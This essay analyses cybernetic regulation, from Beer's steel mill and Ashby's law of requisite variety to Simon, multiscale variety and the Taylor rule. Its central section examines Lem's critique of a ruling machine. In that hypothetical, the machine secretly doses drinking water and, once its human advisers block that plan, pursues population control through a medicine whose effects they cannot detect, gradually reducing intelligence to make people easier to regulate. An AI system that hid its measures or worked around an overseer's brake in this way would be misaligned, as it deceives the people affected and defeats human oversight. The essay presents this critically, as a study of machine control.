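Stafford Beer, who worked in the steel industry in the 1950s, tried to apply Ashby's ideas. According to Pickering, Beer held that "exceedingly complex systems", such as the brain, the firm and the economy, cannot be fully known even in principle, and can still surprise people however much data they collect. This is a stronger claim than Ashby's, because Ashby's limit depends on the capacity of whoever is trying to understand the system, and a larger team might overcome it, while Beer's limit would remain however much that capacity increased.

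Beer thought that companies should therefore concentrate on adapting to events as they happened, and he had little patience with firms that used computers to keep better records. "Most enterprises are directed with the driver's eyes fixed on the rear-view mirror," he wrote.

Beer's alternative was a "cybernetic factory" with three main parts. A T-machine would turn data about the firm and its surroundings into a usable form. A V-machine would turn decisions into orders for buying, production and selling. Between them, a U-machine would keep conditions inside the firm in balance with those outside, as a homeostat does, by changing its own organisation whenever the balance failed. By 1960 Beer had set up a simulation at Templeborough Rolling Mills, which belonged to his employer, United Steel. Each day clerks reduced figures such as the tons bought and the cash at the bank to twelve variables,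 six for the mill and six for its economic environment. Beer could see how to automate the clerks' work, but he had no U-machine, the part that was supposed to run without anyone understanding it, so human managers did its job.

Beer wanted the U-machine to have a great deal of variety, as Ashby's law required. Engineers normally assemble inert parts according to a blueprint, but Beer objected that somebody would then have to design the machine, and "that is just what we do not want to do". He proposed to start with a natural material that already had plenty of variety and constrain it until it did what the factory needed.

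He considered a wide range of materials. In one successful trial, young children learned through feedback to solve simultaneous equations, although nobody taught them the mathematics. He discussed doing the same with mice. After working with water fleas fed on iron filings and with the light-sensitive *Euglena*, he moved on to a tank holding a whole pond community, including hydras, water fleas and a leech. In 1962 he reported that he tinkered with it "from time to time in the middle of the night".

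The trial with the children comes closest of these to a working case of control without understanding, because the children produced correct answers by a method they couldn't have explained. But whoever gave the feedback presumably had to know which answers were right, and nobody knows that in advance for a steel mill in a changing market.

None of the biological trials produced a controller. Pickering says the work failed only because Beer never managed to connect a factory usefully to a living system with enough variety, and not on any point of principle. That seems too kind to Beer's work. Under Ashby's law, variety in a regulator helps only if it follows the disturbances. A pond changes in countless ways, but nothing makes it change in a way that helps the mill when the price of ore goes up. The connections would have had to do that, by making states that were bad for the mill unstable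 for the pond. Beer had not worked out how to make such connections, which was most of the problem.

### What Lem took and what he added

Lem's endnotes and bibliography show where some of his ideas came from. They list two books by Ashby, *An Introduction to Cybernetics* and *Design for a Brain* (1952), and a 1962 paper by Gordon Pask, another British cyberneticist. They don't list Ashby's 1958 paper or anything by Beer.

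| Idea in *Summa Technologiae* | Source Lem gives |
|---|---|
| The intelligence amplifier | Ashby, *An Introduction to Cybernetics* |
| A selector that picks good ideas out of noise | Ashby, with no book named |
| Continuous and occasional regulation | Ashby, *Design for a Brain* |
| Unusual building materials for cybernetic devices | Pask's paper |
| The steel mill that reorganises itself | Beer, with no publication named |
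| The term "black box" | "experts" |
| Only a very complex regulator can cope with a very complex system | None |
| Devices that nobody at all understands | None |

Lem may have read Beer's account of the cybernetic factory in *Principles of Self-Organization*, the collection that also contained Pask's paper. This would explain why Lem's list of materials is so similar to Beer's. Beer had written of building the U-machine out of "colloid, or protein", and Lem suggests colloids as an alternative to his ciliates.

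The missing source for the premise about complexity matters more. Lem had read the book in which Ashby proved the law of requisite variety, and his note about a regulator's "variability" comes close to that law, so he probably drew on it. But the index to the English translation has no entry for the law, and Lem presents the premise as common knowledge. He may have picked it up from discussions among cyberneticists.

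Lem acknowledges his debt to Ashby on the amplifier but disagrees with him. Ashby had pointed out that a source of pure noise will eventually produce any message. A butterfly could accidentally flutter out the binomial theorem in Morse code, and the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air spell it out in binary several hundred thousand times a second. On this view, new theories are easy to produce, and what matters is selecting the good ones. Lem replies that the air also produces billions of pieces of nonsense for every theorem. He would rather start with something less varied but already organised, like a fertilised egg, and let it develop into a theory.

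The number of messages a search would have to test supports Lem here. To pick a theorem out of noise, a selector must test whole messages one after another, unless it can recognise a partly correct theorem and build on it.

Lem's other objection is that scientists do more than select. Before anyone can choose between two paths, somebody has to guess that there are paths. Lem gives the example of measuring processes, an idea that somebody first had to have. He concludes that Ashby's amplifier could not be even a first approximation to an automatic scientist. He has more hope of it as an administrator, and he calls ruling machines the most probable form the amplifier will take. These views are consistent, because a planner who has to divide a budget among a thousand projects already has options and needs only a way to choose between them.

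In Ashby's 1958 argument, and in Beer's account of firms and economies, people do not understand the system that somebody wants to control. Lem's main addition is that they do not understand the regulator either. The closest parallel in Beer is the pond, which he meant to use as a controller although nobody could have drawn a plan of it.

Ashby's definition of understanding offers a way to argue from ignorance of society to ignorance of the machine that regulates it. If a regulator had to have as many states as society, and society had too many for anyone to model, then nobody could model the regulator either. But Ashby's law of requisite variety requires only enough responses for the disturbances that matter, which might be far fewer. For this argument to support his conclusion, Lem would need to show that those disturbances alone are too many for people to keep track of.

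Ashby left open whether a team or a society could understand what one scientist could not. Lem expects devices that no member of society understands even in part, so there would be no knowledge to pool. This is consistent with Ashby's argument but does not follow from it.

### Success on past cases

A serious objection to Ashby's position is that people who control something without understanding it rely on what has worked so far, which may fail as soon as conditions change. Lem repeats one of Ashby's own stories, about two rats. The "clever" rat learns that food always appears in the same place at the same time and eats its fill there, while the "stupid" one learns nothing and only nibbles at what it finds. When the food turns out to be poisoned, the clever rat, whose rule had worked every time until then, dies and the stupid one survives.

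The same thing could happen to the water-bath. A thermostat that has dealt with draughts, sunshine and cold flasks for a year has no response to a power cut, and no one could tell this from its year of good results. More testing would help only up to a point, because a machine with 50 inputs, each with 25 possible values, has so many combinations that a million tests a second for the age of the universe would cover almost none of them.

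Understanding can help people predict what will happen in cases they have not tried. A baker who knows that yeast is alive can work out that boiling water will kill it, without having to spoil a batch to find out. By this standard, a regulator chosen only for its past success is open to Beer's complaint about the rear-view mirror.

Ashby could first reply that the objection requires an understanding that nobody can have. If a system really is beyond human capacity, people can either control it without understanding it or not control it at all. This is a good reply once somebody has shown that the system is beyond the capacity of a team or a society, but until then it may only give people an excuse not to try to understand the system.

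He could add that understanding also depends on past cases. Lem makes this point when he discusses induction, reasoning from past experience to the future, which philosophers have never managed to justify by logic. Lem says that every regulator, including a scientific theory, has to act on incomplete information as though it were complete. Still, what biologists know about yeast is stronger evidence than a record of successful loaves, because it comes from many kinds of experiment and covers more.

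Ashby's best reply is that a regulator doesn't have to foresee a new disturbance if it can recover from one. The homeostat, for example, starts searching again whenever something pushes its needles out of range. Beer wanted his factory to do the same. This works only if the harm shows up in an essential variable, since otherwise nothing will trigger a search, and if the system can survive the mistakes the machine makes while searching.

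Ashby knew that the second condition does not always hold. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* compares someone who buys three lottery tickets with someone who is tried three times for murder. One winning ticket makes up for two losing ones, but the defendant needs to be acquitted all three times. Ashby writes that when every disturbance threatens death, the regulator has done well only if it succeeds every time.

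## Lem's view that such a machine should not rule

Lem imagines a machine in charge of a whole economy to show why nobody should put one there. He calls the exercise a *reductio ad absurdum*, an argument that refutes an idea by following it to an absurd result. It starts with a single factory, and the attempt to correct that factory's behaviour leads to a machine that governs all factories.

### The steel mill

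The factory is Stafford Beer's self-reorganising steel mill, controlled by a "brain". Beer modelled the mill on a living organism, and Lem reports that some experts complained that the model lacked "religion". An organism's only standard of value is its own survival, even if that requires harming other organisms, and biologists do not call a hungry predator wicked. A mill built on the same principle raises harder questions. May it destroy its competitors? Should it maximise production or profit? If new technology made steel unnecessary, should the brain turn the mill into a plastics factory, and if so, why plastics?

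In Lem's account, Beer answered that a board of private owners sits above the brain and makes the general decisions, which the brain carries out as well as it can. Lem thinks this only appears to keep moral questions out of the machine. If the best way to run the mill is to dismiss workers or cut their pay, the brain will do so, and that is a moral decision even though the owners never discussed it.

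Rothfork writes in *Lem* that Lem's nonfiction tries to define cybernetics and technology as morally neutral. There is some basis for this, because Lem compares moral systems to geometries, each of which follows from axioms that people can accept or reject. But the steel mill is hardly neutral, because somebody has to choose its axioms, and its effects on people's lives depend on that choice.

The brain could refer every such decision to a human manager, but then the mill would no longer regulate itself. If it made the decisions itself, it would affect people in ways its builders had not foreseen. One mill might do its job so well that it bankrupted all its rivals and brought down the country's economy. Programming labour law into every mill would protect the workers but might shift the harm to competitors or to steelmakers abroad. Lem expects that a mill designed to take account of workers'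 and competitors' interests would produce less efficiently. In an open market, a mill that ignored those interests would presumably win, which is a reason to impose the same rules on all mills at once.

Lem adds that nobody can ask the brain about the social consequences of each step, because nobody knows its inner states. This matters less than he suggests, because even someone who could read the brain's whole calculation would find the prices of coal and ore but nothing about what a closure would do to the town, unless somebody had included the town in it. Lem also grants that human managers often don't know the far-reaching consequences of their decisions.

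### A machine to govern the machines

The obvious remedy is a higher machine that rules the factories' brains, not people. It would program them to obey labour law, deal fairly with competitors and help end unemployment. Lem thinks such a machine is possible in theory but would cause what he calls, with understatement, "inconveniences".

Because the machine would learn from its mistakes, it might lead the country into a series of terrible crises before gradually pulling it out. Its instructions might also conflict. A machine told both to automate production and to reduce unemployment might report that it could not do both unless somebody paid to retrain the workers who lost their jobs. Even if it eventually knew far more than all the economists combined, it would still act on partial knowledge, and its response to a new threat might shock everyone, including its designers.

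### The birth-rate example

Lem's main example is a country where the ruling machine has finally balanced the economy after many ups and downs. The essential variable is the population's standard of living. The machine forecasts that, at the current birth rate, the population will outgrow the economy's ability to supply it and the standard of living will begin to fall, perhaps next year or perhaps in thirty years. The machine has also received information about a chemical that is harmless to health but makes ovulation less frequent, so that women can conceive on only a few days a year instead of more than a hundred. It decides to add tiny doses of the chemical to the drinking water throughout the country.

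The plan will work only if it stays secret, because people who knew about it would drink from rivers or wells. This leads Lem to *cryptocracy*, his word for rule by measures that the ruled do not know about. The machine could choose secrecy without malice, because informing people would bring back the disturbance that the measure was supposed to remove. Konior's *Existential Technologies* explains the word as deferring too much responsibility to machines, which leaves out the secrecy.

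Lem then adds two safeguards. The machine is programmed to publish every change it intends to make, and a human advisory body can stop any change with a "safety brake". These safeguards easily block the water plan, because the machine has to propose it openly and the advisers refuse.

But the threat to the standard of living is still there, so the machine goes on looking for a response. After a few refusals it may try to get people to marry later, or arrange for small families to be better off. If that isn't enough, it will try something more roundabout.

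Suppose that a medicine prevents tooth decay but also causes a genetic mutation. The mutated gene affects fertility only in combination with a second one, which comes from a medicine that men already take to prevent baldness. The machine has no information about genes. It searches for correlations among millions of social statistics and finds that use of the tooth medicine goes with slower population growth. It therefore does everything it can to spread the medicine. Both genes gradually become common and occur together more often, and the birth rate falls.

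The machine fulfils its duty to publish by reporting the correlation to the advisers. Their scientists test the tooth medicine on animals, which have never taken anything for baldness, and conclude that it does not reduce fertility. The advisers therefore see no reason to use the brake. Nobody has hidden anything, yet people are once again living under a measure whose real effect they don't know. Publication doesn't prevent this, because the machine can publish only the information it has.

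Lem imagines what society might look like after a hundred years under such a machine. People are richer and fewer are unemployed, but every sixth child grows a short tail. Or the population has become less intelligent, because intelligent people are harder to regulate and the machine has tended to reduce their number. Nobody instructed the machine to avoid these outcomes, because nobody choosing its essential variables could have thought in advance of everything worth protecting.

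### How good the example is

The advisers' mistake is easier to avoid than it seems in the story. They learn from the machine that people who take the tooth medicine later have fewer children, but they dismiss this because they cannot reproduce it in animals. They could stop the campaign based on the correlation alone, or test the tooth medicine together with other medicines. If there were 1,000 medicines on the market, only 999 of the 499,500 possible pairs would include the tooth medicine.

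Lem admits that the example is crude and expects a real machine to act more gradually and indirectly, which would make the advisers' job much harder. If the harm required three medicines instead of two, they would have 498,501 combinations to test for the tooth medicine alone. They would also face a stream of other correlations, many of them harmless or accidental. And the harm might take generations to appear, by which time the genes would be widespread and the brake useless.

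As evidence that a medicine can do serious harm that nobody expects, Lem mentions thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects before doctors realised what it was doing. But people introduced thalidomide without any help from a ruling machine, and its harm was an accident, whereas the machine promotes the tooth medicine because of its effect on births. A machine that searches millions of correlations for anything that lowers the birth rate is likely to find harmful side effects of this kind, and will then spread them through the whole population.

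According to Majewski, machine rule fails because a strictly rational ruler clashes with irrational people and because the number of factors involved is practically infinite. Only the second reason fits the birth-rate example. Nobody in it behaves irrationally, since people have good reason to want healthy teeth.

The example does not depend on the machine being a black box either. Although Lem says that nobody can know the ruling machine's algorithm, he explains that here it looks for correlations and uses the ones that keep the standard of living up. Designers who understood every detail of this procedure would still have known nothing about the two genes. Nobody in the story knows the effects on people, so this objection to a ruling machine would stand even if its builders understood it perfectly.

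### The trouble with the brake

The advisers could stop every measure whose effects they do not fully understand. Lem replies that in most cases they would not know whether to stop a measure, and that doing so too often would make the machine's regulation illusory and throw society into chaos.

Lem doesn't connect this with Ashby's law of requisite variety, but the law shows how the brake can weaken the machine's control. Each refusal takes away one of the machine's responses, which does no harm only while the machine has more than it needs. Suppose it has 256 responses and needs them all. If the advisers rule out half of them, it loses one bit of variety, and the smallest number of outcomes it can guarantee doubles. If they rule out all but one, it must respond to every disturbance in the same way.

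Chaos seems too strong a word for what would happen at first. A country that had run its economy without the machine until recently could presumably do so again, however badly. The danger would be greater once people had forgotten how, or the economy had grown too complicated for the old methods.

Lem also asks whose interests the advisers would represent. His example is the United States of the early 1960s, where President Kennedy, in the role of the machine, proposed free health care and pensions and met opposition from those who controlled the brake. Lem evidently regards these as good measures. A brake controlled by one part of society can protect that part at everyone else's expense, and the machine's regulation may then be worse for most people than it would have been without a brake.

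### Possible yet undesirable

Lem thinks that any complex system can be regulated in principle, and he calls the regulation of societies by machine "possible yet undesirable". He has three main reasons for thinking it undesirable.

Lem's first objection applies to a machine that takes over an existing society. No regulator can suspend the laws by which a system works, just as evolution can produce large animals or agile ones but not a whale as agile as a flea. If people also declare some features of their society untouchable, the regulator has even fewer options. Lem's example is private ownership. The brain of the steel mill might find that it could keep the economy stable only by nationalising industry or halving profits, and the owners would presumably object. With those options closed, force may be the only way left to hold the system together. Lem compares the result to a collapsing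 building held up with iron clamps, and says that tyranny, absolutism and fascism arose this way.

This is a good argument against protecting some interests at any cost, but it applies to human governments as well as to machines, since Lem's historical examples all had human rulers.

The second reason is that people want to know about the whole society they belong to. For regulation, each part of a system needs only the information required for its own job. People, unlike the parts of a machine or an organism, object to this. A ruling machine would tend to keep them ignorant because, as the water plan shows, people who know what a measure is for may act to defeat it. For Lem, this tendency towards cryptocracy is enough to make any ruling machine undesirable.

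The third reason is that societies change their aims. Even if people had used sociological research to design a society from the start so that its aims matched the machine's, the two could later differ. The society might want to explore space and later prefer to redesign the human body, while the machine kept working toward the original goal. Lem concludes that a society cannot hand over the burden of deciding its own fate.

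Letting people vote from time to time on new goals for the machine would meet only part of the objection. They would still choose what the machine was for, but they would be in the position of the steel mill's board, which set the goals and left the machine to decide whom to dismiss. Voting for a higher standard of living would not mean agreeing to the tooth medicine.

None of the three reasons depends on whether anyone understands how the machine works inside. The second depends on what people are allowed to know about the machine's measures, and its builders could conceal those measures even if they understood the machine completely.

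### Order through restriction

Societies kept order through religion, initiation rites, family obligations and rules about sex long before anyone thought of a ruling machine. These practices look very different across cultures, but Lem argues that almost all of them served to make individual behaviour less spontaneous and less diverse, because diversity can upset a society's balance.

In Ashby's terms, this reduces the variety of the disturbances. If ten people can each choose independently among four actions, they can produce 1,048,576 combinations, or 20 bits of variety. If custom allows each person only two actions, there are 1,024 combinations, or 10 bits. A regulator that had to respond differently to every combination would then need only about a thousandth as many responses. People can therefore satisfy the law of requisite variety either by increasing the regulator's variety or by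 reducing the variety of what it regulates.

Lem doesn't recommend the second way. He thinks that most societies, especially early ones, have restricted people far more than stability required, and that too many rules are as bad as too few. But a ruling machine could also use this method. The decline in intelligence he imagines is an example, since it makes the population easier to regulate.

Lem had been thinking about this since *Dialogues* (1957), a book of eight conversations between Hylas and Philonous, two characters borrowed from the philosopher George Berkeley. According to Majewski, the last dialogue says that force, repression and prohibition are all meant to simplify a social system by giving individuals fewer "degrees of liberty". The more freedom people have, the harder it is to hold the system together and predict what it will do.

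The seventh and longest dialogue applies cybernetics to capitalism and to the centrally planned economies of the Soviet bloc. Under central planning, more and more decisions move up to a small group of rulers, until the group has more information than it can handle. Philonous compares this to an organism that has to control its heartbeat, breathing and blood chemistry consciously, and so has no time for anything else. Information also has to travel from the edge of the system to the centre and back, so production responds late to changes in demand. According to the dialogue, rulers can also use force to keep a society going when it is no longer stable, which cannot happen in a population of animals.

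Majewski shows that the book still ends with confidence that cybernetics could help people create the best possible social system. Philonous describes politicians as healers who lack training in sociology. Penguin's description of the English edition, *Dialogues* (2021), quotes Lem's later remark about the "almost limitless cognitive optimism" he had felt on discovering cybernetics.

*Summa Technologiae* keeps a weaker version of this hope. Lem still wants a cybernetic sociology that would study how different societies stay stable and look for the best balance between freedom and restriction. But he now says that too many factors are involved for anyone to find an "ultimate formula for a society", and that researchers can only build better and better models.

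In 1971 Lem returned to central planning in an essay added to *Dialogues*. Majewski quotes his account of a plan that demands more than the economy can produce. Managers cannot fulfil all of it, so they use personal connections to compete for the available resources, although the plan makes no provision for competition and the law forbids it. The central authority then loses sight of what is going on. Here the ruler is ignorant of the ruled, the reverse of cryptocracy. The birth-rate example involves both kinds of ignorance, since the machine has no information about the genes and the people do not know what its campaign is doing to them.

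### What Lem would allow

Lem accepts machines in public life for individual economic or administrative tasks, and for modelling social processes so that researchers can learn how societies work. The modelling machines would be "an experimental training ground for the scientists", who would use them on questions too complex for people to answer alone. People would still make the decisions and draw up the plan of action.

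The philosopher Leszek Kołakowski read the book differently. In a November 1964 review, which Majewski discusses, he called Lem "a brilliant ideologist of scientist technocracy", meaning someone who believes that technology can solve every real human problem. Lem replied that he was an ideologist only in the sense that someone in a dinghy in the middle of the sea is one, if he believes the journey will end badly unless he uses the oars and sail well. The passages on the ruling machine support Lem, because in them he expects the technology to work, at least by its own standard, but asks people not to use it. Konior likewise describes Lem as neither a technological utopian nor a naive technocrat.

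In Nautilus' *The Book No One Read* (2014), Lee Billings reads Lem as saying that people can keep control of their fate only by yielding their agency to much more powerful minds, which they may be unable to understand. This fits Lem's expectation that people will need machines to cope with the growth of information in science, but not his view that in government people should use such machines to learn about society and then decide for themselves. Billings's reading is, however, close to what Lem says at the end of the same chapter.

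### Whether people can keep the decisions

If only a very complex regulator can cope with a very complex society, and people refuse to install one, it isn't clear what will regulate that society. Lem's account of customs suggests that the society can regulate itself, as societies always have. But in "Doubts and Antinomies", at the end of the chapter, he argues that this will not be enough for much longer.

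Lem expects that machines will begin by coordinating production, trade and research locally. Their decisions about investment and energy will conflict, so national or continental machines, and eventually a planetary one, will have to coordinate them. People will supervise all this, but the problems will be so complicated that the supervisors will need machines of their own to check the results. Two machines may well give different answers to the same problem, because they will weigh competing needs differently. A supervisor who cannot follow either calculation can only choose between the answers at random.

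Lem puts this as a dilemma. If the coordinating machines cannot handle more variables than people can, there is no point in building them. If they can, people cannot judge the results independently, and a human controller "is not really controlling anything; he only thinks he is". The dilemma leaves out problems whose answers are easier to check than to find. A supervisor who could not have drawn up a railway timetable can still see whether it puts two trains on the same track at the same time. But it is much harder to check whether an investment plan is the best one for a continent.

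Lem thinks a law against machines too clever for people to check would be "pure fiction" because the economy would sooner or later require them. He compares a complex civilisation to a living body, which dies unless it keeps an enormous number of processes within narrow limits, while a simpler civilisation can survive large swings. A medieval city needed only food and water, but a power cut in Manhattan stopped the lifts and the subway trains.

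Even a machine that only gave advice might end up in charge. People could always keep the final decision, but whenever they ignored the machine they would find that its advice had been better. Lem imagines that after several painful lessons humanity might become like a child who always does as it is told. He ends by asking whether the machine's weakness, its inability to force anyone to do anything, would make people any stronger. Majewski calls this power without a subject, because people obey although nobody rules them.

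Lem's later section undermines his earlier advice not to let a machine rule, although it is consistent to say that people should not do this and that they probably will. He first accepts machines built for single tasks, but later describes them as the first step towards a planetary coordinator. Keeping decisions in human hands also fails as the safeguard he proposed, because he later argues that people can keep every decision and still have no control. Lem does not say at what point a society should stop, or how it could.

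His claim that it could not stop is also less secure than he makes it sound. It assumes that people will always choose the better-regulated economy. Yet one of his own objections to the ruling machine is that societies have aims other than stability and can change them, and he says a society has far more freedom to change course than a living organism. People might accept more frequent shortages, or a lower standard of living, in return for an economy that their own officials could follow. If Lem's premise about complex regulators is right, they would have to accept some loss of this kind, but the premise does not show that every society would refuse to.

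## The view that society's regulators can be simple

A society has to choose between a very complex regulator and a worse-run economy only if Lem's premise is true. The case against the premise starts from a book Lem had read, *An Introduction to Cybernetics*. Chapter 13, "Regulating the Very Large System", describes conditions under which a small regulator can cope with a large system, and later writers have added others.

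### Small regulators for large systems

According to Ashby, a large system is hard to regulate because of the variety of its disturbances, and size usually adds to that variety. Each extra part may start in an unknown state, and each part exposed to the outside world lets in disturbances of its own. But a system can grow without facing new kinds of disturbance. If a city doubles its number of street lamps, its electricians have more repairs to make but no new kinds of repair to learn.

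If a regulator is too small for its task, people can enlarge it, or they can lower the standard for an acceptable outcome. Ashby calls lowering the standard "somewhat trivial", but it can greatly reduce the variety the regulator needs. Accepting any of four outcomes instead of only one reduces that variety by 2 bits, so the regulator may need only a quarter as many responses.

Ashby is more interested in cases where regulation looks impossible but isn't, because the disturbances have less variety than they seem to. Suppose a ministry watches ten industries, each of which can boom, hold steady or slump. There are 59,049 possible combinations, or 15.8 bits of variety. If all ten depend on the same export trade and rise and fall together, only three combinations ever occur, or 1.6 bits, and three policies may be enough. The ministry has found a constraint that already existed, whereas Lem's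 early societies imposed restrictions on their members. Ashby writes that such a discovery is a regulator's "only hope" when its capacity is fixed and other methods fail.

Knowledge matters more here than in Ashby's example of the bakers who knew nothing about yeast. A ministry that had never noticed the export trade would think it needed thousands of policies. Understanding a society can therefore make a simple regulator possible.

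Ashby examines repetition more closely than any other constraint. It allows a thermostat with only three responses to handle a year of draughts, sunshine and cold flasks. He thinks most regulation deals with repeated disturbances. A cough clears dust from the airways many times over a lifetime, and a coastal lifeboat goes out as often as people need it. The one possible exception he offers is an observatory that prepares for a supernova, which its director is unlikely to see twice. Much of government is repetitive too. A tax office, for example, sees the same kinds of case every week. Wars and financial panics are more like supernovas, and a regulator that relies on repetition may have no response ready for them.

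Loose coupling also helps. Ashby points out that the animals in a herd of cattle are much more loosely linked than the parts of a single animal, so a lame cow doesn't make the herd lame. Suppose that each of ten farms can have any of eight troubles. Together the farms can be in more than a billion conditions. But if a trouble on one farm neither spreads to the others nor changes the right remedy there, each farmer needs only eight remedies, and nobody needs a plan that covers every combination of troubles.

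Buffering removes some of the need to respond. Stocks and savings buffer an economy as insulation buffers a water-bath. If the harvest can come in at 16 levels, a government that wants a constant supply of bread needs 4 bits of variety, or 16 responses. If a granary makes each group of four harvest levels lead to the same supply, the government needs only 2 bits, or four responses. The granary helps only until a run of bad harvests empties it. *An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* (2014) makes a similar distinction between small and large impacts. A surface can withstand raindrops without a separate response to each, but a system has to respond to large impacts or perish.

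### Near-decomposability

The American social scientist Herbert Simon defined loose coupling more exactly two years before *Summa Technologiae* appeared. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) calls a system *nearly decomposable* if the interactions within its subsystems are strong and those between them are weak but not negligible. Each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run depends only on their aggregate behavior.

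His example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms are good insulators, but each room contains cubicles with thin partitions, and a thermometer hangs in every cubicle. At first the temperatures differ widely. A few hours later, the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature, although the rooms still differ. After several days the whole building is nearly uniform. Once the cubicles have evened out, one thermometer per room is enough to describe how the building's temperatures will change. With 20 rooms of ten cubicles each, an engineer could work from 20 readings instead of 200.

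Economies have some of this structure. According to Simon, the price of a commodity depends significantly only on the prices and quantities of a few others and on aggregates such as the average price level. With 100 industries, a planner would in the worst case have to consider all 4,950 pairs. If the industries fall into ten sectors of ten, with only aggregate effects between sectors, the planner has to consider 450 pairs of industries within sectors and 45 pairs of sectors, a tenth as many.

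Simon makes one exception for consumption, which has strong links to most of the economy because households buy from nearly every industry. A sudden loss of consumer confidence can therefore hurt all ten sectors at once. This weakens the case for regulating each sector separately, but a disturbance that pushes every sector in the same direction has little variety and may need only one broad response.

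A complex system doesn't always need a complex description. Simon writes that "there is no conservation law" requiring the description to be as cumbersome as the thing described. He takes a square of 64 letters in which the same small blocks keep recurring, gives each block a name, and describes the whole square with 35 symbols. Similarly, someone who studies how two nations affect each other doesn't have to trace how every citizen of one affects every citizen of the other. A regulator that has to control only aggregates can work from a description far simpler than the society, a possibility that Lem's premise leaves out.

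Simon also uses a parable to give a reason to expect this structure in complex systems. Two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, build watches of 1,000 parts and must put down their work whenever a customer telephones. Each time Tempus does so, his unfinished watch falls apart. Hora builds stable groups of ten parts and joins these into larger groups, so he loses only a little work. If the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred for each part added, Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long as Hora to finish a watch. Systems made of stable subassemblies should therefore evolve much faster than others and be more common.

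But Simon admits that people may fail to notice or understand complex systems without such a structure, in which case near-decomposability would seem more common than it is. *Simon on complexity* (2013), a commentary on his later work, raises non-linearity as a further problem. When effects are not in proportion to their causes, a weak link between two subsystems can transmit a large disturbance. A small bank may owe little to each of its creditors, for example, but its failure can start a panic that closes much larger banks. Societies can also become less decomposable as more of their parts depend on the same few banks or, as in Lem's Manhattan, the same power grid.

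### Variety at every scale

Ashby's law compares the regulator's total variety with the total variety of disturbances, so it doesn't distinguish a disturbance that affects a single household from one that affects a whole country. *From Big Data To Important Information* (2016) points out that a large-scale controller need not respond differently to microscopic differences in its environment. A *multi-scale law of requisite variety* makes the comparison separately at each scale.

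Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam (2022), in *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity*, prove such a law. They divide the regulating system into components and pair each component with the part of the environment to which it has to respond. The system *matches* its environment if no component is ever in the same state for two situations that require different responses from it. They then measure complexity, in bits, at every scale. With two components, the complexity at scale 1 is the entropy of the pair taken together, and the complexity at scale 2 is the information the two have in common:

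C(1) = H(x₁, x₂)

C(2) = H(x₁) + H(x₂) − H(x₁, x₂)

A system with more components is split into more and more parts, and its complexity at scale n is the information that the nth part adds when each part is measured on its own. The theorem is that a system can match its environment only if it has at least as much complexity as the environment at every scale, provided that both are divided in the same way.

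Their examples include school policy and trade policy. A case with two towns is small enough to calculate. Suppose each town chooses between two equally likely policies.

| Who decides | Complexity at scale 1 | Complexity at scale 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Each town independently | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| The nation, with one policy for both | 1 bit | 1 bit |

If the towns' schools have unrelated needs, the environment has 2 bits at scale 1 and none at scale 2. A single national policy has only 1 bit at scale 1, so it must fail in some cases. For foreign trade, both towns need the same policy, so the environment has 1 bit at each scale. Towns that choose independently have no bits at scale 2, so they will sometimes contradict each other. Each row of the table adds up to 2 bits. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam prove that, in general, any complexity gained at one scale is lost at another, as long as the components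 individually behave as before. An army of ants may have more than enough variety in its small movements, but to shift a large object the ants have to give up some of it and pull together.

Under the theorem, a national regulator can be very simple, since 1 bit is enough for trade policy in this case. But somebody else must supply the variety that the schools need. A simple regulator at the top can be adequate only if the detail either needs no response or gets one from somebody lower down. Even enough complexity at every scale doesn't guarantee success, because the responses may be wrong.

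### A one-line formula for interest rates

Monetary policy is probably the best real example of a simple regulator for a large economy. The Federal Reserve, the central bank of the United States, steers the federal funds rate, at which banks lend to one another overnight. A higher rate makes borrowing more expensive, which tends to reduce spending and slow the rise in prices. Taylor (1993), in *Discretion versus policy rules in practice*, proposed a formula for setting it:

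r = p + 0.5y + 0.5(p − 2) + 2

Here r is the federal funds rate, p is inflation over the previous four quarters, and y is the percentage by which the country's output is above or below its trend. The 2 in brackets is the target for inflation. The other 2 is an assumed value for the interest rate, after subtracting inflation, that suits an economy in balance. The Congressional Research Service's *Evaluating the Current Stance of Monetary Policy Using a Taylor Rule* uses separate symbols for these two numbers.

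| Inflation (%) | Output compared with trend (%) | Interest rate from the formula (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 0 | 7 |
| 5 | +1 | 9 |
| 1 | −3 | 1 |
| 0 | −6 | −2 |

The formula raises the interest rate by one and a half points whenever inflation rises by one point, so borrowing becomes more expensive even after adjusting for inflation. It is a tiny regulator for an economy with millions of prices. It has two inputs and, if the rate moves in quarter-point steps between 0 and 10 per cent, 41 possible responses, or 5.4 bits.

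Taylor found that the formula fitted the Federal Reserve's decisions from 1987 to 1992 remarkably well, apart from a gap in 1987. But the Federal Reserve wasn't setting rates by the formula, so the fit shows that one line of algebra can describe a committee's decisions, not that it could have replaced the committee. *The Taylor Rule*, an assessment of the formula, also remarks that any description of monetary policy will resemble it to some extent.

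Taylor reports a comparison of simulations from nine economic models, each covering several countries. Rules that responded directly to prices and output did better than rules that aimed at the money supply or the exchange rate. How strongly the interest rate should respond varied from model to model. Cochrane, Taylor and Wieland accept that within any one model the best policy responds to every variable and every shock. They want a simple rule that comes reasonably close to the best policy in every model, which is valuable when nobody knows which model is right.

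Settling for close to the best also avoids a theorem that seems to count against simple regulators. Conant and Ashby proved in 1970 that any regulator that is both as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system it regulates, and so must be a model of that system. But the theorem covers only regulators that are as successful as possible, and a central bank that can tolerate inflation a little off target doesn't need a regulator that successful.

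Someone defending Lem could accept all this and reply that the formula regulates very little. It responds to average inflation and total output, and an average can hide large differences between prices. If rents made up half of what people spend and rose by 8 per cent while everything else fell by 4 per cent, average inflation would be 2 per cent, exactly on target. With output on trend, the formula would give the same 4 per cent interest rate as if every price had risen by 2 per cent, regardless of how the higher rents affected tenants.

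The formula also depends on many people. Statisticians have to collect the prices, and banks, firms and households have to turn a change in one interest rate into millions of decisions about what to lend, build and buy. Somebody has to estimate the trend in output, which requires predicting productivity and how many people will want to work. An error of 2 points in that estimate moves the interest rate by 1 point. Taylor adds that deciding whether a rise in prices is temporary means looking at several price indexes, financial markets and surveys. He never meant anyone to follow the formula mechanically, and wrote that operating such a rule "requires judgment and cannot be done by computer". That may no longer be true, but a computer able to make those judgments would be much more like Lem's complex regulator than like the formula.

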